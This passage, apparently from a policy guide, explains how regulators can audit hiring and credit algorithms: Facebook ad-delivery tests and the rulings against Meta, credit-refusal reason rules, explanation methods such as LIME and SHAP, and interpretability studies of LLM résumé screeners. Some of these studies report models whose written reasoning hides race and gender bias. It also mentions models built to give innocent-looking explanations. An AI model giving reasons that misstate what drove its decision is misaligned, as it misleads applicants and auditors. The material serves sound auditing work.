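Outside tests can also show who sees a job advertisement. When a company advertises on Facebook, it chooses an audience, but Facebook's algorithm decides which members of that audience see the ad. Each time a member visits, the platform runs an automated auction among the advertisers targeting that person, as *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) explains.

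In 2021 the campaign organization Global Witness placed Facebook advertisements for four real jobs in the UK, with the same audience setting for all four: adults in the country. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the mechanic advertisement and 75% of those who saw the pilot one. Women made up 95% of the people who saw the nursery nurse advertisement and 77% of those who saw the psychologist one. A general surplus of men or women on Facebook can't explain gaps in opposite directions.

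Global Witness later ran tests in five more countries, including France and the Netherlands. Its *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that it again targeted all adults in each country, with no other criteria. It had to choose a campaign objective, and picked one that showed the advertisements to the people Facebook considered most likely to click on the link. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*, the advertisements ran for two days at a time and the audience figures came from Facebook's Ad Manager. Because the figures were Facebook's own, they were hard for its owner, Meta, to dispute.

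Ekklesia reported that in the Netherlands, women were 97% of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist job, and men were 79% of those who saw one for a chef job. Across all six countries, men were 90.9% of the audience for ads for mechanic jobs, and women were 78.6% of the audience for ads for preschool teaching jobs.

This test reverses the résumé design, since the auditor changes the advertised job and observes the sex of the people who see the ad. It cannot rule out that men saw more mechanic jobs because more men are qualified mechanics. The Intercept (2021) reported that a University of Southern California team addressed this objection by advertising pairs of similar jobs that required roughly the same skills, one at a company with mostly male staff and the other at a company with mostly female staff. Facebook still showed the first kind to more men and the second to more women. A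 regulator running such a test should copy this design.

Global Witness's simpler evidence was nevertheless enough for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarizes the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The institute treated the display of job advertisements as a service covered by Dutch equal treatment law. It accepted that the tests raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut.

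Meta failed to do so. It acknowledged that data on gender can feed into the algorithm but did not refute that this could promote stereotyping, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The algorithm also learns from clicks, which can reinforce existing patterns. The institute held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, and had not shown that it did. Meta publicly pointed out that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender, but this didn't address the complaint, because Global Witness hadn't targeted by gender either.

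France's equalities regulator, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025 after a complaint based on the same investigation. HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports that the regulator found the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and classed this as indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination doesn't require proof of intent, so the regulator could rely on evidence of who saw the advertisements without establishing how the algorithm produced the gap. It recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory, with a three-month deadline.

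Meta rejected the ruling, Reuters reported in *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The decisions of the regulator, the Défenseur des droits, are not binding. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) says that if a company ignores a recommendation, the regulator can order it to act by a deadline and then publish a report naming the company.

### When to choose this method

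Matched inputs are the best choice when the company won't cooperate and nobody has data on which groups real applicants belong to. *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique* (Lütz, 2026) raises the possibility of using such tests, known in law as "situation testing", where other evidence is lacking. It also quotes a 2024 EU directive recognizing that victims of discrimination often lack the evidence they need.

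A regulator could test the hiring tool by submitting matched résumés through the employer's public application page. It would see only rejections and invitations, so it would usually need more pairs than an auditor who could see the scores. It would also have to space out the applications or vary their wording, in case the employer's software blocks duplicates.

The company can also interrupt the test, even unintentionally. The research group AlgorithmWatch ran job advertisements in several countries, and its *Automated discrimination* reports that Facebook suspended all the Spanish ones within hours as a supposed "get rich quick scheme". Google's bidding rules differed from Facebook's, so the results from the two platforms were not directly comparable.

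If the regulator can get the employer's records, it should start with them, because they cover real applicants and include the effects of proxies. It can then use matched pairs to test whether the name itself contributes to a gap. Without the records, a clear difference in results between paired applications gives the regulator grounds to demand them.

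## Checking the reasons given for a decision

Matched applications can show that a tool treats groups differently, but not why it rejected a particular applicant. For some decisions, the law entitles a rejected applicant to reasons. A regulator can easily check that a firm sent those reasons, but it is much harder to check that they are true.

### The duty to explain a refusal of credit

The most detailed rules cover credit in the United States. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse an application. According to O'Shaughnessy, this duty is meant to help people improve their credit or correct mistakes, and to discourage lenders from discriminating. An officer at one lender said it forces developers to ask whether they are "comfortable telling the world" what their model relies on. Other analysts think the notices rarely tell consumers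 anything they can act on.

Under Regulation B, a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the regulation, publishes an official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. It requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored and to include every factor that was a principal reason. If a score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the score, not from a loan officer's doubts. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but states that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

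The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may list "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The notice can therefore be accurate and lawful but leave the applicant to guess what to change.

The CFPB has changed its mind about how these rules apply to machine learning. In a 2020 post quoted in regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020), it acknowledged that its examples of acceptable methods dated from 1982 and might be hard to apply to AI models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) was stricter. Lenders could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and failing to understand their own model was no defense. In a note to the circular, the bureau added that lenders had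 to be able to validate post-hoc explanations, which software computes after the decision, because they only approximate the model. It doubted that validation was possible for every model.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the act, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require the reasons to be accurate. A lender whose software names the wrong factors is breaking the rule, although the withdrawal suggests that the bureau is less interested in pursuing such cases.

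Some states are adding their own duties. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors. A full list of data helps customers spot a debt that isn't theirs, but it doesn't show which of several hundred entries affected the decision.

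The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will cover recruitment as well as credit once it applies. The employer using the hiring tool would then have to say that a score below 70 ended the application and what lowered the score. The article doesn't prescribe a method for finding out what lowered it.

### Two accepted baselines, two different reasons

Even a very simple scoring rule can have more than one "main reason" for a refusal. Suppose a lender computes

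score = 3a + 2b

where a is years in the current job and b is savings, measured in months of income. The pass mark is 32. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 1 scores 14 and gets a refusal.

To say which factor hurt the applicant more, the lender needs a comparison group. Under the CFPB's interpretation, the lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose all applicants average 6 years and 5 months, while those who barely pass average 8 years and 4 months.

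| Comparison group | Contribution of job tenure | Contribution of savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (a = 6, b = 5) | 3 × (4 − 6) = −6 | 2 × (1 − 5) = −8 | Savings |
| Applicants who barely passed (a = 8, b = 4) | 3 × (4 − 8) = −12 | 2 × (1 − 4) = −6 | Job tenure |

Both answers are correct and both methods are lawful. With only two factors, the notice would list both anyway, but with 500 factors and room for four, the choice of baseline can determine which ones the applicant learns about. A lender could also pick whichever baseline produces the less embarrassing list, so an auditor should ask which baseline the lender used and when the lender chose it. Applicants who barely passed seem to be the more useful baseline for a rejected applicant who wants to know what kept them from being approved.

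The 1982 methods assume that each factor adds its own points to the score, but in many machine-learning models it doesn't. The effect of a missed payment may depend on income, the age of the account and hundreds of other inputs, so the lender has no separate score for missed payments to compare with an average. Researchers have developed several ways to produce reasons from such models.

### LIME

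LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates the model around one decision. The software takes these steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the application, each with some details changed at random.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the model's scores.
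5. Report the inputs with the largest weights in that formula.

In symbols, if f is the model, g the simple formula and w(z) the weight of copy z, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

with a penalty for using too many inputs.

For the loan applicant, the simplest version of this procedure would recover the weights 3 and 2 and report job tenure as the stronger influence. It would report the same for every applicant, even one with 30 years in the same job and no savings, because LIME in this form measures how steeply the score changes with each input, not how far the applicant falls short.

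Because the copies are random, two runs on the same application can produce different reasons. A regulator can easily check for this by asking the firm to repeat the run 20 times and report how often the top reasons change. Changing the rule for which copies count as similar can also change the reasons.

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly among its participants. The software package SHAP applies this method to models, treating the inputs as the participants and the model's score as the proceeds.

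Let N be the set of all n inputs. For any subset S, let v(S) be the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others take values from a comparison group. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every subset S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in the average score when the applicant's value of i joins the values already in S. The first bracket weights these changes so that the result is the average over every possible order of adding the inputs.

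With all applicants as the comparison group, the loan example gives four averages:

- neither input known: v = 3 × 6 + 2 × 5 = 28
- only job tenure known: v = 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22
- only savings known: v = 3 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 20
- both known: v = 14

Job tenure lowers the average from 28 to 22 if it comes first, and from 20 to 14 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is therefore −6, and the same calculation gives −8 for savings. Together they account for the full 14-point difference between this applicant and the average one. So for a weighted sum, Shapley values match the CFPB's older method, including its dependence on the baseline.

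The values are easier to misread when a model's inputs interact. Suppose a lender deducts 20 points only from people who have both a recent missed payment and a short credit history. When an applicant with both is compared with someone who has neither, each factor gets a value of −10. But fixing either one would restore all 20 points.

The amount of computation is another difficulty. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, and a credit model may have hundreds of inputs. Shortcuts give exact values for some models, such as those built from decision trees. For others, the software estimates the values from a sample, which adds error. The calculation may also mix different people's data into combinations that no real applicant would have, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats these unrealistic combinations.

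For the hiring tool, someone would also have to decide whether an "input" is a word, a sentence or a fact in the résumé. Deleting the word "nurse" may leave a sentence that makes no sense, so a drop in the score could come from the broken sentence instead of the missing experience.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. To find one after a rejection, the software searches for the smallest change to the application that would make it pass.

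The loan applicant needs 18 more points. Six more years in the job would be enough, as would nine more months of savings, or four more years in the job plus three more months of savings. Which change is the "smallest" depends on how the lender weighs a year of work against a month of savings. Someone who needs the loan soon would prefer to hear about the savings. Programs such as DiCE therefore offer several different counterfactuals, and a lender can set them to exclude impossible changes, such as becoming younger.

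Limiting counterfactuals to factors the applicant can change conflicts with the credit rules. If a past bankruptcy was the main reason for a refusal, a program with this limit will omit it, and the official interpretation of the rules forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason. Lenders can usefully add counterfactuals to a notice as advice, but can't safely use them in place of the reasons.

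Counterfactual explanations are useful to an auditor, who can submit the altered application and see whether it passes. The result holds only for the version of the model tested. A lender that tells people to save for nine months should be able to say what happens if it replaces the model during that time.

### Rating ten methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to determine which methods best fit the act. A legal expert on the team first translated each article into properties that an explanation should have. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must:

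- cite only factors that influenced the output;
- ignore only factors that didn't;
- stay much the same when the input changes trivially;
- be short.

It should also resist deliberate manipulation to some degree. These criteria closely resemble the US rules on credit, which also forbid inventing or omitting reasons and discourage long lists of them.

The team then gave each method a mark from 1 to 5 for every property and combined the marks into an overall score between 0 and 1. The table lists scores calculated from their marks and formula for the nine methods that can explain an individual decision. They ruled out the tenth method, partial dependence plots, for Article 86 because it describes only a model's average behavior.

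| Method | What it returns | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Contribution of each input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule that nearly guarantees the outcome | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | If-then rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| CEM | Details whose presence or absence is enough to settle the outcome | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
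| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| ICE | Curves of the score as one input varies | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| RuleFit | A weighted list of rules | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Decision tree | A tree that imitates the model | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| LIME | A simple formula that fits near one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

These numbers are expert judgments and are less precise than they look. Sovrano and colleagues didn't run the methods on any model. They had ChatGPT propose the marks, then revised all of them after reading the literature. They say that the scores don't prove legal compliance. The rankings held when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they didn't vary the marks. SHAP ranks first because it received 5 out of 5 for both kinds of faithfulness, and those marks assume that Shapley values are computed exactly. If both marks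 were 3, its overall score would fall to 0.67, slightly below that of Anchors.

The scale is also generous, since the team divided each mark by five and a method with none of the desired properties would still score 0.2. The table is a reasonable guide to each method's typical weaknesses, especially the instability of LIME, Anchors and the counterfactual methods, but an employer shouldn't cite it as evidence that a particular explanation is true.

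### Tests on credit models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of explanation tools by the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford. The team built credit models from a representative sample of US credit records from 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a traditional logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The team had seven companies apply their commercial tools to the same models, and ran several open-source tools itself.

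They judged the tools by three standards. Fidelity meant that a tool reliably identified inputs related to the model's decisions. Consistency meant that different tools named the same inputs for the same decision. Usability meant that the output helped people do something, such as improve their chances of approval or meet a legal requirement.

Some tools found relevant information for each of the three legal tasks in the study: explaining refusals, checking for disparate impact and managing risk. No tool was best at all three. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) sums up the findings as grounds for "cautious optimism". The findings are better evidence than expert ratings because the tools were tested on identical models, but the conditions differed from those at a real lender. The credit bureau had masked the descriptions of some inputs,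 so the companies couldn't fully apply their knowledge of lending. The study also doesn't show that a particular lender's tool works on that lender's model, so a regulator should ask for the same kind of test on the model the lender uses.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their work. According to O'Shaughnessy, practitioners have no reliable way to choose between conflicting explanations. They tend to favor the method that seems newer or better grounded in theory, or that matches their intuition.

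Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In the loan example, LIME points to job tenure because it measures slope, while Shapley values computed against all applicants point to savings because they measure distance from an average. Other disagreements are errors, caused for example by too few random samples. An auditor can tell the two kinds apart to some extent by running each method repeatedly. If LIME's results change from one run to the next, the problem is noise. If each method gives stable results and they still differ, the methods are probably measuring different things, and the auditor has to decide which measurement the law requires.

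A firm could exploit this freedom by trying several methods and reporting the most flattering result. It could even deliberately build a model that produces innocent-looking explanations, a problem that falls under defenses against manipulation.

### What an attribution cannot predict

Even perfectly computed Shapley values have a more basic problem. People tend to read a negative contribution as advice to improve that factor. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, if the model can be flexible enough, Shapley values may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the score responds to a change in a factor. The result applies to any attribution method that shares two properties with Shapley values: the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, and the contributions for a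 sum of two models equal the sum of the contributions for each.

To see why, suppose two lenders score people only on how many credit cards they have, and that people are equally likely to have any number from one to five.

| Credit cards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A's score | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Lender B's score | 70 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 60 |

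An applicant with two cards scores 50 with either lender. The average is 60, so the Shapley value is −10 in both cases. But a third card would raise the score by 10 points with lender A and lower it by 10 with lender B. Nobody could tell from the Shapley value which lender they were dealing with.

The theorem makes attributions risky for flexible, unconstrained models, but they can still be useful for others. In a weighted sum such as 3a + 2b, a shortfall in savings always means that more savings would help. Some lenders also restrict their models to respond to certain inputs in only one direction, which rules out a curve like lender B's for those inputs.

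Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a simpler approach. Someone who has stated exactly what they want to know about a model can often find out by running it repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. A regulator would therefore test the claim in the notice this way, using the attribution as a guide to what to test.

### Asking for an explanation aimed at the harm

A regulator may also use explanations to understand a model's overall behavior before allowing a lender to use it. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyzes this case with an economic model. The lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also cares about something else, such as the gap between groups. The regulator can take in only a short summary of the lender's model, in the form of a linear regression of the model's scores on a few variables.

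The regulator has two options. It can allow only simple models, which it understands completely, or it can allow complex ones and set conditions on the summary. Let f be the lender's preferred model, f* the one the regulator would prefer, and x the few variables in the summary. If the regulator dictates the summary's coefficients, the lender ends up with

x·β* + [f(x, everything else) − x·β]

where β holds the coefficients that summarize the lender's preferred model and β* those the regulator demands. The lender obeys on the part that the summary covers and does as it likes with the rest.

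In one of the paper's examples, a hiring manager scores applicants on whether they have a degree and whether they have gaps in their résumé. If the summary describes only the effect of the degree, the company can control that effect, but the manager can still penalize gaps, which may disadvantage women if they have more of them.

For disagreements about what the model should predict, Blattner and colleagues prove that complex models with a controlled summary serve the regulator better exactly when

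min E[(f − f* − x·β)²] < min E[(f* − x·β)²]

where each side uses the coefficients β that make it smallest. The left side is the part of the disagreement between regulator and lender that the summary can't capture. The right side is the part of a good model that a simple one can't capture. Banning complexity therefore makes sense when the two sides disagree strongly and in ways that are hard to summarize, or when a simple model predicts nearly as well.

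They also prove that the summary should use the variables that best explain the disagreement. Standard tools choose the variables that account for most of the score, which may be ones that don't concern the regulator. If the regulator is worried about a gap between racial groups, the best variables are those that best predict an applicant's group, even if they contribute little to the score.

The team tested this on about 300,000 US credit card accounts opened in 2012. The lender's model had 518 inputs, and the summary had five variables. Anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85% was approved. The error column shows the mean squared error in predicting repayment.

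| Rule for the lender | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model, no conditions | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex model, condition on a general summary | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, condition on a targeted summary | Almost 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple model chosen by the lender | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple model chosen by the regulator | 1.0 points | 0.1142 |

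Controlling either summary produced a smaller gap than using the simple models, with better predictions. The gap in average predicted repayment fell from 10.1 points to 4.6 with the general summary and 4.0 with the targeted one, so most of the reduction came from controlling any summary, and targeting added only a modest benefit. In a second test, where the regulator was concerned about losses in a recession, the targeted summary again did only slightly better than the general one. These results are therefore stronger evidence against a blanket ban on complex models than for choosing one kind of summary over the other.

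This analysis assumes an unusually capable regulator, one that has the lender's data, can work out its own ideal model, and can dictate coefficients. The researchers also had to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses. But a regulator with far fewer resources can still use the main idea. An authority worried about career breaks should ask the hiring tool's vendor for the effect of career breaks for each job. If it asks only for "the most important factors", it may get a list headed by skills and years of experience.

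### Testing the stated reasons

The hiring tool's reasons are easier to test than most, because a language model writes them in plain words. They are also easier to distrust, since nothing guarantees that the model arrived at its score by way of the two sentences it printed. An auditor with black-box access can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of rejected applications.
2. For each reason the tool gave, change that fact in the résumé to what a typical successful applicant has, and leave the rest alone.
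3. Make similar changes to plausible factors that the tool didn't mention.
4. Submit every version several times to the version of the tool that made the decision, and average the scores.
5. Count the cases in which an unmentioned factor moved the score more than the stated one.

A rejected applicant who scored 64 might be told that the reason was a lack of management experience. If adding two years of management experience raises the score to 65, while closing a career gap raises it to 73, the stated reason was wrong and the explanation omitted the career gap, which affected the score far more. If the auditor finds such errors in 60 of 200 cases, about 30% of rejected applicants receive misleading explanations, with a 95% margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

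Changing one fact at a time can miss factors whose effects overlap. Suppose the tool deducts ten points if an applicant has a career gap, a string of short jobs, or both. For an applicant with both, removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears to matter. The auditor should therefore also change some facts in pairs, starting with those that an attribution method such as SHAP or LIME ranks highly. These methods are well suited to this because a wrong suggestion adds only a few extra runs.

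The most defensible use of these methods is to refute the reason a firm gives for a decision, because this requires only evidence that the reason is false, not a perfect explanation of the model.

Attributions can also supply the reasons in a credit notice, under some conditions. If the score is a simple sum, each factor's contribution is exact once the lender has chosen a baseline. For more complex models, the lender should fix the method and baseline in advance, record both, and show by changing the inputs that the factors it names affect the score. The withdrawn circular called for lenders to be able to validate their approximations, and the duty to give accurate reasons is hard to meet without validation. If two reasonable baselines produce different reasons, the lender can list both sets as long as the notice stays short.

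Feature attributions cannot show that a model does not discriminate. SHAP would have given ethnic origin no weight in the Dutch student-grant algorithm, even though students with a non-European migration background faced more checks.

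## Examining the inside of a model

The Dutch algorithm used only a few facts about each student, but a language model processes the whole résumé. It can infer an applicant's sex or race from a name, a college or a club, and that inference can affect the score. An auditor with white-box access can look for the inferred sex or race in the model's activations, then change those activations and see whether the decision changes.

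### How a concept can be a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of several thousand numbers. These numbers act as the coordinates of a point in a space with several thousand dimensions.

To find out how a model represents an applicant's sex, researchers run it on résumés with women's names and on the same résumés with men's names. They average the activations for each group and subtract the men's average from the women's. This mostly cancels out whatever the groups have in common, such as job titles and degrees, and leaves a direction that runs from "man" to "woman".

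In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. The men's average is (2, 1) and the women's is (6, 4). Dividing the difference, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives a direction of length 1, u = (0.8, 0.6). An activation v has a position along this direction, called its projection and written ⟨v, u⟩, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in v and u. The men's average has a projection of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and the women's has 7.2. An applicant with the activation (7, 2) has a projection of 6.8, close to that of the women's average.

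ARI's *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), written for policymakers, uses the well-known example of adding the vector for "woman" to the vector for "king", which produces something very close to "queen". But it is uncertain whether all of a model's concepts break down into simple directions like this.

### Probes, steering, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a trait from activations. A common form is

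P(woman) = 1/(1 + e^−(⟨v, w⟩ + c))

where researchers fit the weights w and the constant c to examples with known answers. In the two-number example, even the rule "a projection above 4.7 means a woman" would work as a probe. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it for the decision.

Steering tests whether it does. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running:

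v′ = v + α × u

If the score changes, the direction can influence the decision. But a large α may push the model into a state that no real résumé would produce.

Both methods require the auditor to choose a concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few at a time:

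v ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Nearly all the f values are zero for any one token. Researchers label a direction, or "feature", by looking at the texts for which it is active. ARI describes a feature that was active when a model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages. When researchers boosted the feature, the model's answers were about the bridge whatever the question.

Most features match a concept less neatly. ARI also describes one that seemed to mean "starts with the letter S" but often stayed inactive for the word "short". An auditor who relied on a feature labeled "female applicant" could likewise miss some female applicants.

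Activation oracles are language models that answer questions in ordinary words about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting nearby words. An auditor could feed an oracle the screening model's activations and ask, "What does the model assume about this applicant?"

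In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that other models had learned to hint at without saying. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrong and tend to answer even when their confidence is low.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed how oracles are trained, which made them more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. They also note that oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle may answer correctly by reconstructing the text the model had read. In the hiring example, an oracle that answered "a woman" might only have recovered the name "Maria".

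### How realistic prompts brought hiring bias back

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment for the screening tool. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove race and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such an instruction still worked when the prompt was more like one a real employer would use.

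The researchers took 111 real information technology résumés, varied the names to signal race and sex, and asked language models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The results are averages over the four instructions. In the simple version of the test, the gaps in interview rates between races and between sexes were about two percentage points or less.

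The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the race gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

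Meta's description mentions people "from all backgrounds", so Karvonen and Marks suspected that its language about diversity caused the gaps. They removed those phrases, but gaps of a similar size remained. Other changes to the prompt also had hard-to-predict effects. The race gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write out their reasoning first, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

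The models' written reasoning would have given a recruiter no reason to suspect this bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. None of its explanations acknowledged the signal.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

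Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. Their edit has four steps at each layer:

1. Average the activations for the two groups, giving r₊ and r₋.
2. Find the direction between them. Divide each number in r₊ − r₋ by its usual spread σ (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero), then scale the result to length 1. Call it u.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩).
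4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to the midpoint: v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u.

They did this for race and gender together, subtracting one such term for each.

In the two-number example, without the division by σ, the midpoint is b = (2.2 + 7.2)/2 = 4.7. The applicant at (7, 2) has a projection of 6.8, which is 2.1 above the midpoint, so the edit subtracts 2.1 × (0.8, 0.6) and gives (5.32, 0.74). After the edit, every applicant has a projection of 4.7, and the part of each activation at right angles to u stays the same.

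Editing requires access to the weights, so Karvonen and Marks could test it only on the four open models. They calculated the directions from a separate set of artificial scenarios, not from the résumés. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1.

It also worked on résumés that signaled race only through an alumni group. Some mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory.

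The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3 model. A cruder edit that set the projection to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Based on the first half of the study, a regulator can treat a vendor's bias test as weak evidence if it used a simpler prompt than the employer uses. The auditor should test the screening tool with the vendor's full instructions and the employer's own job descriptions.

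The edit adds evidence about the cause of the gap. The directions came from different data, and removing them closed most of the gap, so the models' representation of race and gender very probably contributed to it. That would matter in a direct discrimination case.

But the edited models may still contain information about race, because the edit neutralizes only one direction per trait at each layer. The study covered only Black and white applicants and men and women, so it provides no evidence about age, disability or other ethnic groups. It also can't explain why a model rejected a particular person. The remaining gap could still matter, since a gap of 2.5 percentage points amounts to 2,500 people if 200,000 applicants are divided equally between two groups.

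### Results from newer models

Later studies confirm some of these findings. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used Karvonen and Marks's résumés to test seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. One language model read a sample of the applications and proposed traits that might affect the decision. Another rewrote the applications to add or remove each trait. The researchers then tested whether the seven models' decisions changed and whether their written reasoning cited the trait.

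Every model had at least one gap of about 3 to 5 points in favor of Black applicants or women that its reasoning mostly didn't mention. In a similar test on loan applications, some models favored applications with a formal tone or signs of good English. A lender's auditor might not think to test for these preferences, although they could disadvantage immigrants. Arcuschin and colleagues found this with black-box access.

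*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, using about 24,000 pairs of applications for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, called back white applicants 2.1 points more often than Black ones. Every later model either showed no clear race gap or favored Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

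These gaps are smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found, but the prompts were simpler. Gao and colleagues gave the company's name and location but didn't describe its culture or ask for only the top candidates, so their results don't show whether realistic details would bring back larger gaps in the newest models.

Neither study repeated the internal edit. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tested a similar edit, removing a gender direction from language models that make recommendations, and concluded that this may redistribute their sensitivity to gender instead of resolving it. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that another similar edit reduced unfairness on the paper's own measures, but warns that the method doesn't certify a model as fair in general. The hiring tool's vendor should have to repeat the matched-pair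 test after installing such an edit, as it would after adding an instruction to the prompt.

### Equal decisions with a race signal inside

A model can also treat groups equally in a test while its activations still contain a signal that could change its decisions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) studies this with mortgage applications. Both authors work at the Bank of England, but the paper does not represent the Bank's views.

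Researchers gave Google's Gemma-3 12B model 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The approval rates for the two groups were 27.1% and 27.3%, and only 22 pairs received different decisions. Yet the average difference between the model's activations for the two applications in each pair grew from layer to layer until just before the end, where it almost vanished.

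Tripathy and Buckmann then took 32 approved applications with white-sounding names and steered them toward the average for Black-sounding names. At the highest strength, 40 times the average difference, steering in the middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. When they steered refused applications with Black-sounding names the other way, far fewer decisions changed to approvals. In Qwen2.5, another open model, steering mainly affected the decisions for applicants with Black-sounding names.

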